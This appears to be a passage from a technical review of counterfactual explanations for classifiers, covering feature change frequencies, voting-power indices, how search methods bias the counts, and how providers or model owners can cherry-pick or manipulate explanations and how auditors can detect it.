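For a climber in mild weather, any change to the temperature or the activity alters the recommendation, so both features have a necessity of 1. For a reader in freezing weather, hot weather would alter it but mild weather would not, and skiing would alter it but climbing would not, so both features have a necessity of 0.5. Change frequencies can miss this difference because counterfactuals include only the changes that alter the recommendation, not the changes to the same feature that fail. If we count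 the counterfactuals that change only one feature, the climber has two for each feature and the reader has one for each, so both features have a frequency of 50 per cent for both friends.

Amgoud and Cooper proved that no method can, for every input, report only features for which every change alters the decision. For the reader in freezing weather, no such feature or combination of features exists. Amgoud and Cooper also found that nearly all existing generators guarantee only that the particular new values they return will alter the decision.

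### An applicant who lacks four items

A feature's change frequency can depend heavily on which counterfactuals we count. Suppose a bank's model adds up points and refuses an applicant who is three points short. The applicant lacks four items that would earn points: A is worth 3, B and C are worth 2 each, and D is worth 1.

There are 16 combinations of items that the applicant could supply, including none at all. Twelve of them reach three points: the eight that contain A, and also {B, C}, {B, D}, {C, D} and {B, C, D}. The minimal change sets are {A}, {B, C}, {B, D} and {C, D}. Here are six ways to score the items:

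| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Flips the decision alone | yes | no | no | no |
| Share of all 12 successful combinations | 67% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Share of the 4 minimal change sets | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the smallest change sets | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

When each minimal change set counts equally, A ranks last, although it is the only item that reverses the refusal by itself. An item's count is the number of minimal sets that include it, and an item that works alone is in only one. Each of the other items reverses the refusal when paired with either of two others, so it is in two.

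A search for the fewest changes returns only {A}, so A has a change frequency of 100 per cent and every other feature has 0. These frequencies do not show that an applicant who cannot supply A has three other ways to succeed.

An item's Shapley value is the probability that it brings the total to three when the applicant supplies the items one at a time in random order. A does this if it comes first or second, because no other item is enough alone. If A comes third or fourth, the first two items have already reached three points. A's Shapley value is therefore one half, and the other items share the remaining half equally.

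Counting all 12 successful combinations also puts A first, but by a small margin. The percentages have a high minimum, because even an item worth no points would appear in half of the successful combinations.

The three percentage rows are all change frequencies, and they follow the same formula:

fⱼ = Σ w(S), summed over all sets S that contain j

where w(S) is the share of counterfactuals whose changed features are exactly those in S. Only the weights differ. The model and the applicant are the same throughout, yet A's frequency is 25, 67 or 100 per cent.

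If A were worth 30 points instead of 3, these frequencies and the Shapley value would stay the same. They depend only on which combinations reach the threshold, and those would not change. For the same reason, D scores as much as B, even though B is worth twice as many points.

More alternatives make the ranking worse. Suppose the applicant could supply A or any two of ten items worth two points each. There are 45 such pairs, so A appears in one of 46 minimal change sets, or about 2 per cent. Each weaker item appears in nine, or about 20 per cent, even though A is as decisive as before. A's Shapley value also falls, to 2/11 (about 0.18), but it is still the highest, since the weaker items get about 0.08 each.

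An auditor can guard against this mistake with little extra computation by running the generator once per feature with all the others frozen. If the search is thorough, these runs show which features can flip the prediction on their own, and the auditor can list those features separately from the change frequencies.

### Interchangeable features and backups

Suppose that a lender accepts anyone who has a guarantor or collateral. For an applicant with neither, the two features are interchangeable, because adding either one flips the refusal. For an applicant with both, each is a backup for the other, and the acceptance flips only if both disappear. The scores for each of the two features are:

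| | Applicant with neither | Applicant with both |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | refuse | accept |
| Minimal change sets | {guarantor}, {collateral} | {guarantor, collateral} |
| Change frequency over these sets | 50% | 100% |
| Necessity score (k = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency score (k = 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The change frequency is higher exactly where the necessity score is lower. The applicant with both a guarantor and collateral could lose either one and still get the loan, so a frequency of 100 per cent does not mean that a feature decides the outcome. But the frequency differs between the two applicants, unlike the Shapley value.

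The more interchangeable features there are, the lower each one's change frequency. If any one of ten documents would reverse a refusal, each appears in only a tenth of the minimal change sets, even though each is sufficient by itself. A generator that does not optimise for diversity might return the same document every time, giving that document a frequency of 100 per cent and the other nine zero.

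Chockler and Halpern's main disagreement with Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues also comes from backups. In an election where one vote is enough and three people vote for the candidate, no single vote is a but-for cause of the win. The only actual cause is all three votes together. Halpern's definition still accepts one vote as an explanation, because it guarantees the win whatever the others do and is part of an actual cause. The definition that Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues use requires an explanation to contain a whole actual cause, so it accepts only the three votes together. Chockler and Halpern find this unreasonable, and note that it has the same effect on images. If a cat's ears and nose are enough for the label "cat", and so are its tail and hind paws, one would want to accept either pair as an explanation.

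### Sets that preserve a prediction and sets that flip it

The single vote and the cat's ears and nose are minimal preserving sets. The current values of the features in such a set guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and no feature can be removed from the set without losing that guarantee. Computer scientists call these sets abductive explanations. They also study contrastive explanations, which are minimal change sets that meet a stricter condition. Changing only some of the features in the set must not flip the prediction, whatever values they are given. Counterfactual B in the Lending Club example raised income to its average and lengthened the credit history. If a much higher income alone would have flipped the prediction, those two features are not a contrastive explanation.

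Every minimal preserving set shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If the two had no feature in common, we could change all the features in the contrastive explanation while holding the preserving set fixed, and the prediction would have to both flip and stay the same. Each collection also determines the other. The minimal preserving sets are the sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation but would miss at least one if any feature were removed. The contrastive explanations are related to the minimal preserving sets in the same way.

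The applicant who lacks four items is certain to be refused as long as A and any two of the other three are missing. The minimal preserving sets are therefore {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}. A appears in all three, and each of the other items appears in two. A therefore ranks first by how often it appears in the sets that preserve the refusal, although it ranks last by how often it appears in the sets that flip it.

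In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) define a well-known score, a feature's formal attribution, as the share of minimal preserving sets that contain it. The score counts what keeps a prediction in place, although its formula looks like a change frequency. They illustrate it with a small tree-based model that predicts an income of less than $50,000 for a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works 40 hours a week or less. The two minimal preserving sets are education with working hours and education with marital status, so education gets 100 per cent, and hours and marital status get 50 per cent each. The corresponding contrastive explanations are education alone, and hours together with marital status. Counting those instead gives all three features 50 per cent.

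*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes formal feature attribution as an "unbiased" measure of influence. The score has no sampling error once the list of sets is complete, but the choices to count preserving sets rather than change sets and to weight every set equally can each alter the ranking.

A complete list is also hard to obtain. Yu and colleagues note that, for some kinds of model, even deciding whether a feature belongs to any minimal preserving set is probably harder than the problems in NP. Their approximation searches for change sets, collects preserving sets as a by-product and can stop at any time. The list may also contain many redundant sets. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, showed that ignoring constraints between features can produce a very large number of redundant explanations.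 In a count, each redundant set adds to the scores of the features it contains.

Some features matter because they stay the same. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) consider a model that returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. The input is (1, 0, 0), so the model returns 0. Changing either x₂ or x₃ alone flips the result, so each has a change frequency of 50 per cent, while x₁ has a frequency of zero. But changing x₂ works only while x₁ remains 1. Their conjunctive counterfactual explanations list both the features that change and the features that must keep their values for the new prediction to be certain. A change frequency does not count this supporting role. For example, job tenure may never change in an applicant's counterfactuals, but switching jobs could still stop the other changes from working.

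Ignatiev and colleagues also describe the search for the fewest changes in logical terms. A long-standing theory in philosophy holds that "if P had been true, Q would have been true" is correct if Q holds in all the possible worlds closest to ours where P is true. If distance is the number of features that differ, the closest inputs with another prediction are those with the fewest changes. For the four items, the only such set of changes is {A}. The theory gives a clear meaning to the frequency of 100 per cent, but only if distance treats every feature as equally easy to change.

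### Voting-power indices and their axioms

The problem of scoring features from lists of sets is older than machine learning. Political scientists and game theorists have several rival indices for how much power each committee member has when certain coalitions can pass a motion. These indices apply here if we treat the features as voters and say that a set of features wins if changing it can flip the prediction. The minimal winning coalitions are then the contrastive explanations. These are the same as the minimal change sets if each feature has only one alternative value, as the four missing items do.

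The Holler-Packel index counts the minimal winning coalitions that contain a voter. Dividing this count by the total number of minimal winning coalitions gives the change frequency over those sets. The Deegan-Packel index gives each minimal winning coalition one unit of credit and divides it equally among the members, so each member of a two-voter coalition gets half a unit.

The other two main indices look at coalitions of every size. The Banzhaf index takes all the coalitions of the *other* voters and gives the share that a voter turns from losing to winning by joining. The Shapley-Shubik index does the same but weights the coalitions so that every order of joining is equally likely, and it is the Shapley value of the voting game. For the four missing items, the indices give:

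| Index | A, flipping sets | B, C and D, flipping sets | A, preserving sets | B, C and D, preserving sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel, as a share | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Deegan-Packel, as a share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Banzhaf | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Dividing the credit removes A's disadvantage over flipping sets but only produces a tie. Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik put A first and give the same scores for both kinds of set. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* that these two indices give equal scores for both kinds of set in every classifier. The scores are equal because whenever adding a feature to a set of changes makes a flip possible, there is a matching case in which holding that feature fixed makes the original prediction certain. They also proved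 that Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel can give different scores for the two kinds of set.

All four indices satisfy two axioms. A feature scores zero exactly when it belongs to no minimal set, and if one feature belongs to every minimal set that contains another, it scores at least as high as the other. The indices differ on efficiency, the axiom that scores add up to a fixed total. Shapley-Shubik and Deegan-Packel scores add up to 1. The Holler-Packel and Banzhaf totals vary, and are 1.75 and 1.25 for the flipping sets in the table.

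The sources seem to disagree about symmetry because they define it differently. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, proved that Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel satisfy symmetry in the sense that renaming the features does not affect the scores. Létoffé and colleagues list both as violating a different version, which requires two features with the same effect on the value of every coalition to score the same. The counterexample gives coalitions values that do not match the minimal sets being counted. With winning sets as defined above, two features that play the same role always get the same score.

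Biradar and colleagues also showed that each index is the only one to satisfy a particular set of axioms. The Holler-Packel axioms are symmetry, a score of zero for features in no minimal set, scores that add up to the sum of the sizes of the minimal sets, and minimal monotonicity. Under minimal monotonicity, a feature's score must not fall if it keeps all its minimal sets and gains more, even when we compare two different inputs or models. The Deegan-Packel axioms are the same, except that the scores must add up to the number of minimal sets. The proofs concern preserving sets, and the 2023 paper leaves contrastive explanations to future work.

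These theorems support the raw count, but a change frequency is a share. For both the applicant who lacks four items and one whose only possible change is to supply A, A belongs to a single minimal change set, {A}. Minimal monotonicity therefore requires the same score for both, and the raw count is 1 each time. The change frequency, however, is 25 per cent for the first and 100 per cent for the second. Comparing a feature's frequency between applicants, or averaging it into a global score, therefore mixes up the feature's role with the number of alternatives each applicant has. Scores that always add up to 1 cannot avoid this. Biradar and colleagues proved that no such score based on minimal preserving sets can satisfy symmetry, minimal monotonicity and the zero condition together.

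Counting complete lists of minimal sets can still work well in practice. Biradar and colleagues tested it on classifiers built to deceive LIME and SHAP, using records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The classifiers relied on race for realistic inputs and on two decoy features for the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. When the classifier was built to deceive LIME, LIME never ranked race among the top three features. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices, computed over preserving sets, ranked race first or joint first for 84.5 per cent of defendants. A third index, responsibility, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that contains the feature. It ranked race first for 92.1 per cent of defendants, but it also ranked each decoy first or joint first for 60.1 per cent, compared with 15.7 per cent for the other two indices. Responsibility ignores how many sets a feature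 belongs to, so ties are common.

Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf are not always the best choice. Both may require checking a number of sets that grows exponentially with the number of features, and sometimes a user needs the simple but-for test, which compares the full coalition with the coalition that lacks one member. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) examines this test as an index in its own right. It is the only index in the paper's comparison whose score for a feature always equals the effect of removing that feature alone. However, it gives every feature zero when they are all backups for one another, whereas Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf always credit at least one feature as long as adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one.

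That condition holds by definition if a set wins whenever *some* change to its features flips the prediction. It can fail if each feature has a single replacement value, such as its average or a masked pixel. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which part of a photograph was enough for the label "ladybug", but revealing 20 more of its original pixels changed the label to a kind of newt. Naudot and colleagues describe a three-player game in which any one or two players win but all three together lose. If the players are features, each can flip the prediction alone, and each appears in a third of the minimal change sets. But the Banzhaf index gives all three a score of zero, because each feature's positive and negative effects cancel out.

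## How the search method shapes the counts

For the applicant who lacks four items, item A had a change frequency of 25, 67 or 100 per cent, depending on how much weight each set of changes received. In practice, the generator determines those weights. Developers designed most generators to find a few useful counterfactuals, not a representative sample, so the weights are a by-product of how each search works.

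### Gradient search from random starting points

The method of Wachter and colleagues finds one counterfactual at a time. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues write its loss function with the weight on the distance instead of on the prediction:

yloss(f(c), y′) + λ₁ dist(x, c)

Here yloss measures the gap between the model's output and the target. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the features in whatever direction lowers the loss.

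The features that a counterfactual changes can depend on how the distance scales them. Suppose a lender's score rises by 1 point for every £1,000 of income and by 2 points for every year in the current job. An applicant who is 8 points short needs either £8,000 more income or four more years. If we divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, say £8,000 and five years, the distances are 1.0 and 0.8, so the search changes only the years. If we divide by the feature's range instead, say £200,000 and 40 years, the distances are 0.04 and 0.10, so the search changes only the income. The change frequency of income goes from 0 to 100 per cent for the same model and applicant. A few very high earners are enough to cause this, because they widen the range but barely affect the median absolute deviation.

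When a score is linear and distance is the sum of the scaled changes, the closest counterfactual changes only the feature with the largest product of weight and scale, provided that its permitted range is wide enough. With the median absolute deviations above and a limit of two more years in the job, the closest counterfactual adds two years and £4,000, and both features have a frequency of 100 per cent. Minimising squared distance changes every feature with a nonzero weight, because several small changes add less to the distance than one large one. For a feature such as capital gain, whose median absolute deviation is zero, the software has to divide by some other number, which determines how much changing the feature adds to the distance.

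A single run yields one counterfactual, so Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues repeated the search from new random starting points. With a linear score, every run should reach the same counterfactual. A neural network's loss can have several local minima, and how often each feature changes then depends on how many starting points lead to each minimum. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, started some of their searches from values drawn uniformly between each feature's minimum and maximum. A feature with extreme outliers will then usually start far from the applicant's value, and it counts as changed unless the search brings it all the way back.

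### DiCE's joint loss

Wachter and colleagues had suggested that several diverse counterfactuals may help people more than the single closest one. DiCE's gradient method looks for k of them together by minimising

(1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(x, cᵢ) − λ₂ diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The diversity term is the determinant of a k × k matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals at distance D, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

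Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues set λ₁, the weight on distance, to 0.5 and λ₂, the weight on diversity, to 1. For the applicant who is 8 points short, with distances scaled by the median absolute deviation, two identical counterfactuals that change only the years in the job give a loss of 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.40. If one of them changes income instead, the distance part rises to 0.45, but the two are 1.8 apart, so the diversity term is 0.87 and the loss falls to −0.42. DiCE would therefore return one counterfactual of each kind, and both features would have a frequency of 50 per cent. With λ₂ at 0.05, the added diversity would lower the loss by only 0.04, less than the 0.05 added by the extra distance, and the frequency of years in the job would return to 100 per cent.

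The number of counterfactuals requested, k, also affects the counts. Once the set contains the smallest changes that flip the prediction, any further counterfactual must either make a larger change or resemble an earlier one. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues therefore expect the leading feature's frequency to fall as k rises. Their published local scores are averages over several values of k, typically from 1 to 8, so each score combines sets of counterfactuals with different makeups.

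They also report that their results held for other values of the two weights, so real models may be less sensitive to the weights than this two-feature example. The choice between the two loss functions mattered more. On the German credit data, DiCE's two highest-scoring features for 98 per cent of the test applicants were the number of existing credits and the number of dependants. With Wachter's loss and random restarts, the top feature was the credit amount.

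Categories have no natural scale, so every distance measure needs a rule for them. A common rule adds 1 to the distance for any change of category, and divides a numerical change by the feature's range. As Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, this favours continuous features, because a small numerical change adds almost nothing to the distance. DiCE's clean-up step has the opposite effect, because it reverses only small continuous changes. If an applicant's counterfactual contains two small changes and needs only one of them, the order in which the step tries the features determines which one is counted.

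### Random and genetic search

Random search has no loss function to minimise, so the counts depend heavily on the range of values permitted for each feature. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a guarantor or an income of at least £45,000, and refuses an applicant who has £30,000 and no guarantor. The search picks one of the two features at random and draws a new value for it. If incomes may range from £0 to £200,000, 77.5 per cent of the new incomes lead to acceptance, compared with half of the draws for the guarantor. Income then accounts for 0.775/(0.775 + 0.5), or 61 per cent, of the successes. If the user lowers the maximum income to £60,000, only 25 per cent of the new incomes succeed, and income's share drops to 33 per cent, below the guarantor's.

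Removing duplicates also changes the counts. Only one counterfactual adds a guarantor and changes nothing else, but thousands change only income, each to a different amount above £45,000. A search that keeps only distinct results, as DiCE's does, will therefore return far more counterfactuals that change only income than ones that only add a guarantor. DiCE's second round of random changes reduces this imbalance, because identical copies can become distinct when another feature changes.

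Genetic search starts with a population of candidates and scores them on criteria such as validity and closeness to the input. It keeps the best, combines pairs of them by taking some feature values from each, occasionally inserts a random value, and repeats. A useless change can survive for many generations if the same candidate also contains a useful one. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) found that DiCE's genetic search changed about 74 per cent of all features on average, against 32 to 40 per cent for its random search. For one woman in the census data, the genetic search changed five features. One of them, a statistical weight that the census bureau attaches to each record, went from 195,693 to 195,695.

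### Looking up real cases

Other generators search the training data for a similar record that the model puts in the wanted class. This record is a combination of values that really occurred, but it may also differ from the input on features that the model ignores. If the generator returns the record unmodified, the frequencies of feature changes therefore reflect variation in the data as well as the model's behavior.

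Brughmans and colleagues tested several versions of a generator called NICE, and their results show how much a later selection step can affect the counts. For the same woman, aged 26, the model predicted an income below $50,000. The plain version of NICE returned a 43-year-old neighbour who differed from her in race, age, statistical weight, capital gain, weekly hours and country of origin. The version that optimises sparsity took only the capital gain of $8,614 from that neighbour, which was enough to flip the prediction. Race therefore has a frequency of 1 in the first result and 0 in the second, although both used the same neighbour.

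The choice of neighbour also depends on the settings. Brughmans and colleagues used the NICE code to reproduce the lookup in Google's What-If Tool, with numerical features scaled differently and a different rule for which records qualify. For this woman, the lookup returned a 29-year-old from Ecuador. The counterfactual changed her marital status, relationship and occupation, among other features, but not her capital gain.

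### The distribution behind a frequency

A change frequency estimates the probability that a counterfactual from a particular generator changes feature j:

fⱼ(x) = Pr(cⱼ ≠ xⱼ), for c drawn by the generator

More runs give a more precise estimate of how often each feature changes across the generator's distribution of counterfactuals, but they cannot show that this distribution is the one we care about. For most generators, nobody has written the distribution down. It results from the starting points, ranges, stopping rule and treatment of duplicates, so changing any of these changes the quantity being estimated.

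One remedy is to choose the distribution first. For example, an analyst can draw altered inputs by a published rule, keep those that flip the prediction, and give each a weight wᵢ that falls with its distance from x, such as exp(−dist(x, cᵢ)). The weighted frequency is then

Σᵢ wᵢ 1[cᵢⱼ ≠ xⱼ] / Σᵢ wᵢ

A count estimated from random draws has a definite meaning, and anyone with access to the model can reproduce it. But with dozens of features, most draws land far from the original input x, and a few nearby counterfactuals can dominate the estimate.

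Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlowNet*, train a neural network to do the sampling. It picks a feature, picks a new value for it, and continues until it chooses to stop. Their training method, a generative flow network, aims to make the probability of each finished counterfactual proportional to a reward:

R = validity^λᵥ × proximity^λ_d × plausibility^λₚ × sparsity^λₛ

The sparsity factor is exp(−(m − 1)) when m features change. For the census data, λₛ is 0.8, so each additional change multiplies the reward by e^(−0.8), or about 0.45. All else being equal, a counterfactual with two counted changes should appear a little less than half as often as one with a single change.

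The actual sampler departs from this in several ways. The sparsity factor counts only categorical features, and the proximity factor penalises only the size of numerical changes, so a tiny change in age carries almost no penalty. Training also uses a "reward temperature" of 40, which anyone reproducing the distribution needs to take into account. The standard procedure then discards invalid results and keeps those with the highest reward, so frequencies computed after this selection no longer follow the stated proportions. Furman and colleagues also acknowledge that finite training makes the proportionality approximate.

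### CounterFlowNet on the census data

Furman and colleagues compared CounterFlowNet with three other generators on census data with four numerical and eight categorical features. They used DiCE's lookup of real cases. C-CHVAE searches a compressed representation of the data and then decodes the result into a complete new record. DiCoFlex samples from a generative model. The table gives the average share of each kind of feature that changed:

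| Generator | Categorical features changed | Numerical features changed by more than 5% of their range |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE (real cases) | 5% | 50% |
| C-CHVAE | 6% | 98% |
| DiCoFlex | 49% | 97% |
| CounterFlowNet | 27% | 36% |

They also published a percentage for each feature. CounterFlowNet's highest were years of education (19.9 per cent), age (18.3 per cent) and occupation (15.4 per cent). DiCE and C-CHVAE concentrated on age, capital gain, capital loss and weekly hours, each with more than 17 per cent. These figures are almost certainly shares of all changes rather than change frequencies, because C-CHVAE changed 98 per cent of the numerical features substantially, so the change frequencies of those features must be close to 100 per cent.

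The model was probably the same for all four generators. Furman and colleagues write that they kept the original classifier, a neural network, and divided numerical values into 64 bins only when generating counterfactuals. They do not restate this for the feature percentages, and they used a single random seed for the experiments in this part of the paper. If the classifier was the same, the profiles differ because of the generators, not because the model relied on different inputs.

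The binning may also have affected the percentages. In the examples that Furman and colleagues print, people have a capital gain of $781 and a capital loss of $34. These are the midpoints of the lowest bins, which contain zero. If a program compared one of these midpoints with an unbinned zero from another generator, it would count a change that no search had made. Furman and colleagues do not state how large a change must be to count toward these percentages, so this error is possible.

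The CounterFlowNet paper describes the method's use of features as more balanced, and suggests that DiCE and C-CHVAE may overlook workable changes to categorical features. This balance helps someone who wants several options, but it does not make CounterFlowNet's ranking a more accurate account of the model, because a model might rely on only four numerical features.

### Disagreement among ten algorithms

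The largest comparison of generators is the one by Brughmans and colleagues. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 tabular datasets and explained 200 test inputs per model with ten counterfactual algorithms. They added SHAP and Anchors, a method that looks for conditions sufficient to keep a prediction in place, which brought the total to 192,000 explanations. Each counterfactual algorithm returned at most one counterfactual per input, so the average share of features it changed is also its average change frequency across features. The middle column gives the results for the 26-year-old woman, whose record has 14 features:

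| Algorithm | Type of search | Features changed for the woman | Average share changed, random forest | Average share changed, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, genetic | genetic | 5 | 74% | 74% |
| CFproto | gradient | 10 | 58% | 50% |
| CBR | real cases | none found | 55% | 44% |
| What-If Tool | real cases | 7 | 45% | 45% |
| NICE, plain | real cases | 6 | 44% | 45% |
| DiCE, random | random | 2 | 40% | 32% |
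| SEDC | best-first | 6 | 38% | 31% |
| NICE, plausibility | real cases | 6 | 33% | 30% |
| NICE, proximity | real cases | 1 | 19% | 15% |
| NICE, sparsity | real cases | 1 | 16% | 14% |

On the same random forests, then, an average feature had a frequency of 0.74 with one algorithm and 0.16 with another.

Brughmans and colleagues measured how much someone could control an explanation by choosing among the ten algorithms. On average, at least one algorithm left a given feature unchanged in 99.6 per cent of cases, so a person could keep almost any feature out of the explanation. At least one algorithm changed the feature in 62 per cent of cases for the random forests and 63 per cent for the neural networks. For the woman in the table, at least one algorithm changed each of the 14 features except capital loss.

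The 99.6 per cent is less alarming than it looks, since the sparsest version of NICE alone leaves about 85 per cent of features unchanged. The 62 per cent is more informative, but a few algorithms that change nearly everything can push it up. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) give an example of this in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, where a provider could include any of a refused credit applicant's 14 features by switching between algorithms. The What-If Tool's lookup changed all 14 by itself, while DiCE changed only the applicant's other investments and SEDC only the bank account.

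Pairwise comparisons avoid part of this problem. DiCE offers genetic and random searches in the same library. On the random forests, the random search did not change 70 per cent of the features that the genetic search changed, and the genetic search did not change 44 per cent of those that the random search changed. The proximity and sparsity versions of NICE agreed much more closely, with corresponding figures of 17 and 8 per cent.

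Disagreement varied widely between datasets, and neither the number of features nor the model's accuracy explained much of it. The type of model made little difference. Algorithms that try to produce plausible records together covered about 58 per cent of the features, compared with about 37 per cent for those that optimise only closeness or sparsity. Most of that gap probably comes from how many features each algorithm changes.

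The study compared individual explanations, not rankings by change frequency. Two algorithms may choose different features for one applicant and still produce similar averages over 200 applicants. But averaging can only remove differences that vary from applicant to applicant. If a distance measure treats changes to income as small for everyone, the bias toward changing income remains in the global frequency. The study's range of algorithms was also narrower than it appears, since four of the ten were versions of NICE.

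### Choosing a favourable result

A bank that explains its own refusals may have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warned that explanations which highlight selected features give decision makers unchecked power. Goethals and colleagues list three ways a provider can use that power without changing the data or the model. It can switch to another explanation method, change the settings, or rerun a random algorithm until it returns a convenient explanation. Every counterfactual obtained this way is still correct, in that it flips the prediction.

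Hinns and colleagues define a counterfactual as cherry-picked if it is not the best available under the ranking rule that the provider was supposed to follow. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a 30-year-old woman who has an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. The bank finds two counterfactuals. The first raises her income by €3,000 and changes her gender. The second raises her income by €1,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age. If the rule is to make the fewest changes, the bank should report the first. If the rule is to minimize Euclidean distance with scaled features, it should report the second, which is slightly closer, at 1.025 against 1.044. A bank that chooses the rule after seeing both can hide the role of gender and still point to a respectable criterion.

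They then tested whether an auditor could detect such a choice, using a random forest on the census data and DiCE's random search with ten seeds. The provider secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, an auditor with the code could see that closer ones existed. When it instead claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor could not detect the avoidance from the first ten people's explanations, because counterfactuals often tied for the fewest changes. Among the first 100 people, eight explanations changed more features than necessary.

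Detection was harder when the auditor did not know the seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, each with and without the restriction on sensitive features, and averaged over 500 people per run. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one. An auditor who expects manipulation to make explanations worse would miss these cases. The search seed also mattered more than the model seed, the reverse of the result for the four online courses, so an auditor cannot assume in advance which matters more. Switching between DiCE's search methods made a bigger difference than changing the seed of the random search.

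Hinns and colleagues prove that detection is impossible with only the explanations and no limits on the possible models and methods, because any explanation could have come from some combination of model and method. Knowing the type of model can help. In a linear model, a higher income either always raises the score or always lowers it. If a bank claims to use such a model but, in its explanations, tells men to earn more and otherwise identical women to earn less, the claim must be false.

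Change frequencies give an auditor somewhat more evidence than a single explanation does. If a provider avoids changing three features in every explanation, each will have a frequency of exactly zero, and an auditor can rerun the search with only those features free to change. A more careful provider could let them change occasionally, or choose a distance scale that treats changes to them as large. Their frequencies would then be low rather than zero, and the published table would look normal.

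### Models trained to mislead the search

A model's owner can also interfere earlier, during training. Slack and colleagues showed that an owner can train a neural network so that gradient-based searches make it look fair when it is not. An auditor who starts the search from people's real data finds that two groups need changes of similar size to get a better prediction. But if someone first alters the favoured group's data in a small, specific way, the same search finds much smaller changes for that group. In one example, the alteration was half a year in a man's age.

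"Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated" tests four search methods, including Wachter's and DiCE's, on data about German credit applicants and crime in American communities. Its models are trained so that slightly altering the input before the search leads to smaller changes for the favoured group. The alteration made those changes 2 to 20 times smaller, with little loss of accuracy. For Wachter's method on the crime data, the average distances were 35.7 and 35.3 for the two groups, so the model looked fair. The alteration reduced the favoured group's distance to 1.8.

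Slack and colleagues measured the size of the changes, not which features changed. But their method leads the search to a distant local minimum when a closer counterfactual exists, and the two counterfactuals will often change different features. The frequency of feature changes from the same search could therefore also mislead an auditor. The experiments covered only neural networks and searches that improve a counterfactual step by step, and they assumed that the model's owner knew which search the auditor would use.

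Adding random noise to the starting point was the most effective defence. On the crime data it reduced the advantage from a factor of 20 to 1.2, although the model's accuracy fell from about 81 to 75 per cent. Random starting points reduced the advantage to 4.3, while starting from the average of the favourably classified records left it at 16.9. Searching over fewer features and using a smaller model also helped, but a network with a quarter of the parameters was only 72 per cent accurate. An auditor can vary the starting points without the owner's cooperation, but the owner decides the model's size.

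### Fixed settings and reported ranges

The simplest protection against steering is to fix the procedure before anyone sees the results. Hinns and colleagues recommend publishing every setting and random seed, and limiting the search by iterations rather than seconds, because a faster computer searches further in the same time. They also suggest that a policy set the seeds in advance, so that the provider cannot choose among them. For a change frequency, the published settings should include the permitted ranges, the distance scale, the number of counterfactuals requested, the treatment of duplicates, the threshold for a change and any frozen features.

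An auditor who reproduces a published result knows that the stated procedure can generate it, but not how many other procedures the provider tried first. Goethals and colleagues therefore want regulators to agree on standard methods and require independent audits, with full disclosure of methods and settings as a short-term measure. If the provider grants access to the model, an auditor can also run a separate analysis that doesn't rely on the provider's choices.

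Repeating the search with many seeds shows how much one generator's results vary by chance. It cannot reveal a bias that all the runs share, so the analyst also needs generators that search in different ways, such as a random search and a lookup of real cases. These generators should all use the same model, inputs, frozen features and threshold, because otherwise a difference in the frequencies might come from the set-up rather than the search method.

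A feature's average frequency across generators depends on which generators the analyst includes. Five of the nine algorithms that found a counterfactual for the 26-year-old woman changed her capital gain. Four of those five were versions of NICE, and all four copied the same value, $8,614. Counting NICE once would reduce the frequency of capital gain changes from five in nine to two in six. Brughmans and colleagues raise a similar concern about algorithms that merge several counterfactuals into one explanation, since different ways of merging them may also produce different explanations.

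It is better to report how often each generator changes a feature, along with the range across generators. Suppose education has frequencies between 0.55 and 0.70 with three generators, and no other feature exceeds 0.40 with any of them. Education then ranks first with all three. If occupation instead ranges from 0.10 to 0.60, the analyst should report that its rank depends on the generator and look at the individual counterfactuals to find out why.

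## Agreement with SHAP, LIME and other importance scores

Researchers who count feature changes usually check the counts against established importance scores, such as SHAP values. Close agreement would suggest that the counts reflect the model and not just the method that generated the counterfactuals. Published comparisons range from strong correlation to none, and the correlation often depends as much on the dataset as on the methods.

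### CERTIFAI's count on the diabetes data

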